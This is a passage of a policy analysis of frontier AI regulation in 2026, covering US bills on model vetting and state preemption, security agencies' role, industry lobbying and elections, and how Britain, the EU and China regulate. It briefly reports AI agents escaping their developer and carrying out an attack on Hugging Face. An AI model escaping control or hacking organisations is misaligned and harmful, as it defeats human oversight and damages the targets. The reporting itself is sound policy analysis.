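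Security officials also have evidence that other people can't see. Senator Warner used General Rudd's account of the classified exercise to argue for mandatory testing. Legislators who receive such briefings may find them more convincing than a company's published test scores. Those without access have to decide how much to trust the person describing the evidence. In public, the bills' sponsors have relied more on events that anyone can look up. Houchin, for instance, cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had become public that week.

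Security agencies' involvement could also bring help from the defence and intelligence committees. These committees write bills that Congress passes almost every year, so a frontier AI rule could become law as part of one without winning its own vote. The FRONTIER Act didn't take this route, and the security agencies had a supporting role in the draft that preceded it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) put CAISI in charge and listed the Defense Department and intelligence agencies among those it would work with. Opponents of regulation can use defence bills too, as House leaders considered doing in November 2025.

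Security agencies can also offer developers a rule they can accept. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support for the voluntary vetting in the May draft. A review of a few weeks burdens a large company much less than a licence or a sudden export ban. It also lets the company show politicians that it takes the danger seriously.

So far these mechanisms have done more to attract sponsors than to produce laws. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

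### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies and their critics sometimes support the same rule for different reasons. In a 1983 article called *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated such alliances with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had a strong financial interest in keeping it.

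David Sacks's charge that Anthropic sought regulatory capture through fear-mongering is a version of the "bootleggers and Baptists" argument, with the company as a bootlegger that presents its commercial motive as a moral one. In the simplest version of the theory, the bootlegger gains because the rule shuts out competitors. Voluntary vetting doesn't shut them out, because a start-up could ignore the May draft and release its model while Anthropic and OpenAI waited for officials. Companies also reportedly asked for 14 days of government access instead of 90. A firm that wanted the review to hold back smaller rivals would have had less reason to shorten it.

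The companies could still gain in other ways. In May the White House was preventing Anthropic from giving Mythos to more organisations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, received less scrutiny, according to Kahn. Using one procedure for all companies might have freed Anthropic from a restriction its main competitor didn't face, and given OpenAI some assurance that officials wouldn't impose a similar restriction on it later. Customers might also prefer models the government has examined, as some open-weight developers fear. And mild vetting might persuade Congress that a stricter law is unnecessary.

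The opposition of other rich AI companies doesn't settle whether vetting protected established developers. If it did, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies also build advanced models, should have liked it. But if customers treated vetting as a seal of approval, the companies with the best models at the time would have gained most, and those trying to catch up would have had a reason to object.

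Yandle's account better fits limits on Chinese open-weight models and preemption of state laws. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for limits on these models, which compete with their own products at much lower prices. A security restriction would remove that competition, as the Sunday law did for the bootleggers. Preemption would save every large developer the cost of following different state laws.

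OpenAI is harder to classify than Anthropic. The company supported the vetting. But Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future has mostly worked against strict AI rules.

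The security agencies don't fit either role well. Like the Baptists, they provide a public justification for the rule, but they also want to use the product themselves, and soon. The alliance may therefore produce early access but little that makes the developer's work harder, a pattern that roughly fits the June order.

Even where Yandle's account fits, it explains only why a rule has supporters, not whether the rule is good. Closing bars on Sundays might have helped or harmed public health, regardless of how much bootleggers earned from it.

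### Who is left out, and where the allies disagree

A security coalition has little place for people whose main complaint about AI isn't hacking or catastrophe. The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the June draft, the Great American AI Act, a "hard no" and called it a giveaway at workers' expense, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A critic quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) complained that the draft left out protection against discrimination in jobs, housing and health care.

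The state laws that Trahan was willing to give up in June show what can be lost in such a bargain. Her office's list included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires large companies to label AI-generated pictures, sound and video. Artists and people worried about faked videos care about these laws. But the laws do little to stop a model from hacking into a bank, so a sponsor focused on Mythos could give them up fairly easily.

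People who want safety rules have disagreed most openly about state law. In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). But Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption of state law a "non-starter" in June, and more than 200 lawmakers of both parties from 42 states opposed it, according to Route Fifty.

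Officials worried about China want different rules for Chinese open-weight models than defenders who rely on those models do. Open-source developers can support testing for dangerous abilities and still oppose a rule that treats all published weights as suspect.

Liability divides the coalition along different lines. The June draft kept ordinary product-liability claims, as Scott Bessent would want, but OpenAI has backed limits on liability. A company can therefore accept government testing partly because it hopes the tests will help it in court, while its allies want companies to face both testing and lawsuits.

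Military use is an especially difficult issue for security officials and safety advocates to agree on, because someone can want to keep a model from criminals without wanting any limits on how soldiers use it. In May, Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos, as did some safety advocates, but he had also punished Anthropic for limiting the military's use of Claude.

The deepest split is over whether to slow development. The organisations that signed the September letter told senators that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity", and some want to slow development. The NSA says it wants American companies to go at "full speed". The NSA and these organisations can all support a 30-day review, but they probably can't all support the SAFE AI Act's proposed power to limit how fast models improve.

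### Other explanations for the growth in support

The OpenAI incidents gave legislators a more public reason to act than anything the NSA had said. In September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House asked their leaders to respond urgently. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the request followed the attack on Hugging Face. The members called such incidents "warning shots" with implications for economic and national security. The September letter to the Senate also cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and mentioned neither Mythos nor the NSA.

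These incidents are hard to separate from the security case for regulation, because an agent that hacks a company is a security problem. But limits on who may use a model would have done little to prevent them, so the September letter asked for independent audits of how companies develop AI, as well as tests of the finished models.

Public opinion also added pressure. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

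These majorities are large, but people had been worried for some time. Kahn reports that when Trump dropped the order in May, repeated polls had already shown that most Americans, including most Republicans, feared AI's effect on jobs. Concern about children and local data centres was also widespread. This helps explain why politicians of both parties saw little risk in supporting regulation, but not why they wrote a particular bill in a particular month. Many of the fears also have little to do with the NSA's work.

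Companies mostly lobbied against regulation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in June that the proposed audits could expose trade secrets. Leading the Future and a rival network that favours regulation, Public First, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny. Over two-fifths of it went to one New York race, to support or oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

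*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By then, a candidate could reasonably wonder whether the industry's support would win more votes than it lost.

The November results looked like a defeat for the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on losing sides in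 those races and $28.3 million on winning ones.

White's totals combine AI and crypto spending, and much of the money in those races probably came from crypto, since Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the whole general election by 26 October. Democrats also did well generally, so a Republican could have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that AI affected some important races, but through anger about data centres. A voter who objects to a data centre's noise and higher electricity bills may have no preference between licensing and voluntary security tests. The results made it politically safer to oppose the industry, but they provide little evidence of how voters want frontier models regulated.

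### Why the bills stopped displacing state law

The treatment of state law is a useful test of these explanations because it changed in writing, on known dates.

| Date | Proposal | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | States could not enforce laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model for three years |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | States could not add their own rules on the catastrophic risks that the bill covers |
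| 19 November | Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act outline | States could adopt stronger rules |

The security argument from the agencies and their allies in Congress usually favors federal rules over state ones, because hackers and foreign spies operate across state borders and state governments can't run classified tests. If security involvement explained the change, one would expect them to have argued for stronger state laws. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI's risks "don’t stop at state lines". Mythos also helped bring Trahan into the June compromise. The security case therefore probably contributed to preemption that month.

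State legislation also contributed. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI law resembling those in California and New York. Regardless of Mythos, a third state with its own rules gave companies more reason to want a single national standard.

Bargaining with critics best explains the change between June and July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the day of the draft's release that a safety group thought the draft did too little. Bullock predicted that most AI safety advocates would support the bill or become neutral if it clearly displaced only the state laws it replaced. The sponsors then moved close to that position. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* attributes the narrower preemption to seven weeks of comments from interested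 groups, and quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Other critics responded similarly. The July bill left states free to regulate child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, this met Public Knowledge's central concern, and the group now supports the bill. The OpenAI incidents can't explain much of this revision, because OpenAI disclosed its responsibility for the Hugging Face attack only two days before the bill was introduced.

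The change between July and November is harder to explain. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July version still overrode state safeguards, and the September letter asked Congress to set a strong minimum and let states exceed it. The November bills did that. They came 16 days after an election that gave Democrats control of the next Congress, so Trahan no longer had to offer preemption to get a bill before a Democratic House, though she would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

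Part of the apparent shift comes from comparing different people. Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, helped write the June and July versions but had not joined the November revision. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, who released the SAFE outline, weren't sponsors of the earlier bills. Trahan is the best case because she worked on all three versions of her own proposal. In July she was still praising a "single, clear national standard", so she changed her position on stronger state laws within the next four months. The incidents, the September letter and the election all fall within that period, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate their effects. The election best explains why she could proceed without Obernolte's terms.

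Praise from Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is the main reason to think that more than Democratic bargaining power was involved. Maloy praised the SAFE outline because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that earlier in 2026 the White House had put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Utah and Florida over state AI laws. That pressure may have made Maloy more protective of her state's powers, or she may simply hold the traditional conservative view that states should govern themselves. Either way, her stated reason has nothing to do with the NSA.

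The next Congress will provide a better test. If Houchin and Obernolte support a federal law that lets states pass stricter rules, security concerns will have kept Republicans in the coalition without preemption. If they leave, displacing state law was probably a large part of what attracted them in June.

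## How Britain, the European Union and China combine security and market aims

Concern about national security does not always lead to binding rules. Britain has no frontier AI law, even though its model testers work closely with its intelligence agencies. The European Union (EU) has much stronger legal powers over frontier models, but its AI Act leaves national security to the member states. China also has binding rules, but they deal mostly with the content AI services provide to the Chinese public.

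### Britain's testers and their links to intelligence

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, according to his *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025). Ten days later he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute did not deal with free speech or decide what counts as bias, which other parts of the department handled.

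The statement also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. If Kyle described the earlier work correctly, the renaming changed how the government presented the institute more than it changed the institute's work.

AISI, Britain's main tester of AI models, is a civilian body formally separate from the intelligence agencies, and it publishes many of its results. But Kyle wanted it to draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and Britain's nearest equivalent to the NSA. AISI's other partners include the defence ministry's science laboratory and the wider "national security community". In the United States, by contrast, the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as dangerous.

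The NCSC's public statements in 2026 were mainly about defence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March the NCSC described rapid progress by AI models in simulated attacks, at about £65 per attempt, but also found the models noisy and fairly easy to detect. In April its head, Richard Horne, warned that AI would first expose organisations that had neglected basic security. The NCSC has since proposed Cyber Shield, a system in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses while others defended against attacks. These statements are closer to Sean Cairncross's argument for hardening computers quickly than to Pete Hegseth's wish to restrict the models.

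### The missing British law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reports that the government was later drafting a bill to address public safety while supporting its growth agenda.

Britain still had no such law on 18 November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. The report lists ten gaps in British oversight. The government cannot require a developer to hand over a model, report an incident or stop a release. AISI relies on cooperation, so a company that disagrees with its assessment can release the model anyway.

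Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the government's fullest recent account of its plans in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled that early laws protecting child factory workers achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain now has the opposite problem with AI, because AISI employs over a hundred technical experts who have no frontier AI law to enforce.

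The measures announced that day were more modest than the speech. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill is mainly about protecting essential services, so the changes might help a hospital prepare for an attack without giving anyone power over the AI model used by the attacker. Narayan told developers not to release systems they couldn't control, but had no statute to back this up. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, questioned whether the pledges went far enough.

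The government has moved faster on using AI for defence. Two pilot projects helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its own systems, and it is expanding the programme. This suits both security officials and ministers who want public services to adopt AI.

The government's desire for growth is one likely reason Britain has no such law. Kyle presented security as a condition for the government's AI growth plan, and the October announcement promised "good growth and reindustrialisation" alongside better defences. The Commons committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output. But the committee thinks people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so it sees regulation as a way to get that growth.

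*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Most of the companies a law would cover are American or Chinese. Parliament could set conditions for selling their models in Britain, but a developer that disliked them could delay its British launch. Staying out of the whole EU would cost it more.

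### How the EU regulates hacking ability without a security power

The AI Act mainly regulates what companies put on the European market. Under the EU's treaties, each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The Act therefore does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. For example, a member state's intelligence agency can use an AI hacking tool solely for national security without EU approval. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the exemption applies whether a public body or a private company does the work.

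The word "exclusively" matters because a company may sell the same system to an army and a bank. National security is also hard to separate from public security, according to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog. For example, a police force might use one program against both terrorists and burglars, and it is unclear how far the exclusion would apply to that program.

The European Union can still regulate a private company's model because the model might harm people across the single market. The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or widely usable models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. One of the Act's recitals lists offensive cyber capability as a source of that risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

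A model is presumed to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The threshold in Biden's 2023 order and the FRONTIER Act is ten times as high. GPT-4 would be above the European threshold but well below the American one.

The Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Another article allows fines for failing to comply of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

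The Commission can also talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises legally binding. The White House has no comparable way to enforce the promises in its September accord. But the EU does not license models either, and by the time the Commission acts against an open-weight model, thousands of people may have copies.

### What the EU simplified and what it kept

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to reduce companies' burdens, publishing the changes on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, justified the changes partly as a way to enable innovation in business and public services.

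The main delay was to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that help decide whom to hire. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the rules for stand-alone systems now start in December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The same law strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, and let it inspect companies on site when supervising AI systems within its remit.

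The EU delayed its rules on everyday harms, such as unfair hiring, but its systemic-risk rules for the most capable models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as planned. This resembles what critics of security-led regulation fear, but European security agencies probably weren't the cause, since the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, five months before Mythos.

### The European wait for Mythos

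The EU's legal powers did not get it quick access to Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. The Parliament also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its own new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier then said that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

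Anthropic agreed at the end of May to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to settle how ENISA would keep the model secure. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that testing of Mythos 5 had begun, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

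By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The American export controls explain at most 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the start of testing. The threat of enforcement may have led Anthropic to move faster, but the Commission has not said so, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

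ENISA's tests also differ from a formal evaluation by the AI Office. ENISA advises governments and helps them defend their networks, and it got the model through an agreement with its developer. If ENISA found something alarming, the Commission would probably have to investigate under its own powers before ordering specific safeguards. The AI Office began enforcement with 36 people, according to The Next Web, so it may need ENISA's expertise.

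*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU's AI Office should be able to test models' hacking ability itself. CEPS says Europe was "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure when ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to petition Anthropic for access. CEPS considers existing law mostly adequate for companies but weak against model files that anyone can copy. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but people could still download the model.

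CEPS would put legal duties on the sites that distribute open-weight models, such as Hugging Face. This could stop casual users and give officials a place to send warnings. A capable attacker could still get a copy elsewhere, a problem CEPS acknowledges with bans, so the proposal would do more to reduce careless use than to stop foreign spies.

### Reactions to the June shutdown

The June export controls had shown Europeans that Washington could cut off even the access they already had. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the reaction as a "wake-up call". A day later the Commission said the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models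 that might become unavailable overnight.

The Commission complained that foreigners were treated unequally, a common issue in trade disputes. Losing access to the model was a problem for European defenders even though Americans lost it too.

### The case for assured allied access

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski make the most developed case for solving this problem. They argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States can withdraw access to it within days, while attackers can keep using open-weight models or ordinary commercial accounts. An ally could therefore lose its best defensive tools while still facing attackers whose tools are nearly as good.

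Building a rival model would be too expensive for almost every country. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020. One frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but one American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

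Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want allies to negotiate for access as they would for energy or weapons supplies. An agreement would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier broke its promises. They also want producer countries to keep models available to allied cyber agencies, incident responders and critical infrastructure operators even during a general shutdown. Under such an agreement, AISI could have kept testing Mythos 5 in June.

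The history of GPS gives a reason to doubt these promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that such promises are "never fully credible", which weakens their case for relying on one. A president who thought a model was an immediate danger might break the agreement and pay compensation later.

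The stronger part of their plan is the fallback, in which a government would store the weights of an open model and own enough computers to run it. They estimate this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The government would regularly test switching to the stored model, so that a shutdown would weaken its defenses but not disable them. The fallback would still be expensive for a small country, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run Kimi K3. A model stored today will also fall behind within months.

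They answer several objections. If export controls leak, an ally may still lose access for the months it takes an equivalent model to appear. They accept that older models will be good enough for longer if AI progress slows, but think it would be unwise to plan on that. They also doubt that June was a one-off, since governments tend to reuse powers they have tried.

The size of the danger is harder to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most break-ins still exploit basic failings, and that a country short of money would almost certainly gain more from improving ordinary security than from training models. They also don't show that the 18-day shutdown led to a break-in at any allied organisation. Their argument therefore supports inexpensive precautions better than it supports a large national AI programme.

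Wider access also makes leaks more likely, an issue that Anthropic and ENISA spent part of the summer on. An assured-access agreement would need similar security terms, preferably settled before the next emergency.

### China's security aims

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures forbid AI services to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, and require them to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment.

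*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document for these assessments, lists 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample test, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit discourages companies from passing the test with a model that refuses too many questions to be useful.

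China's worries about data overlap with these political aims. The document tells companies to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or otherwise harmful. Under separate rules, companies need a government assessment before sending "important data" abroad.

Chinese officials also want to depend less on foreign technology. The 2023 measures encourage Chinese work on AI algorithms, software and chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, although Chinese AI developers wanted such chips. The security concern helped Chinese chipmakers but could have slowed Chinese AI companies.

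Chinese policy is less specific about hacking. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that people could use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code. The framework is guidance, and neither it nor the 2023 measures set a level of hacking ability at which a developer must hold back a model.

An older Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, could matter more as AI models find more software flaws. It requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in them to the industry ministry within two days. It also bars people from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The state therefore learns about many flaws early, and could either have them repaired or use them for spying. The American government faces the same conflict of interest, but no general law makes manufacturers report every new flaw to it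 this quickly.

### China's industrial aims

China's government also wants people and companies to use AI almost everywhere. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target under its "AI Plus" plan of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan supports open-source development too.

The 2023 measures show how the aim of growth can soften a security rule. The Cyberspace Administration's first draft, in April, would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version asked them to take steps to improve both. It also excluded research and products not offered to the public in mainland China. Several industry and science agencies co-issued the final version, which suggests that the internet regulator had to compromise.

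This exclusion leaves a gap for frontier models. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot in Shanghai must control the chatbot's political answers, but a company that only tests a hacking model internally may fall outside the measures. The measures also don't clearly apply to publishing model weights for foreigners to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse AISI's hacking tasks, whatever checks it had passed in China.

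Beijing could still restrict its companies' models. It has controlled exports of some AI technologies since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think it might act if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington would keep the versions they had downloaded but might not get later ones.

### Talks between the United States and China

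American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a public commitment about models that can hack.

An agreement on hacking would be harder to check. A country can promise not to release a dangerous model to the public while its intelligence agencies keep using it, and to check, an inspector would need access to some of the country's most secret work. Open weights make some of the checking easier, since they let British and American testers examine Kimi without Beijing's permission, but Chinese testers can't do the same with Mythos 5.

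Talks on safety incidents might be a more realistic start, because both governments would want to know if an escaped agent was attacking them. Britain plans to make AI a central subject of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on whether Britain could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

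### Who tests, who can block a release and who prevails

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AISI, with the developer's consent | The AI Office by legal power; ENISA by agreement | Companies assess their own public services and the internet regulator reviews them |
| Who can block a release | No one under a frontier AI law | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but does not approve it first | The internet regulator can hold back a public service in mainland China |
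| Who prevails when security and growth conflict | Growth ministries so far on binding rules; security bodies have shaped the testing | The Commission, which has eased everyday rules but kept those on systemic risk | The internet regulator on political content; industry agencies have won exceptions for research |

The last row is partly an inference, because governments rarely publish their internal arguments. In Britain, for example, the lack of a law could reflect disagreement about its contents as well as a decision to put growth first. Narayan's speech appeared under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the AI minister may have to represent both sides of the argument.

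The EU is the strongest evidence that binding rules do not need a security agency behind them. In 2024, before Mythos existed, European legislators gave the Commission power over dangerous models through a product law. The Commission has yet to show that it would use this power against a major American model. The Next Web notes that Washington increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute, so an order to withdraw such a model could bring retaliation against European exporters.
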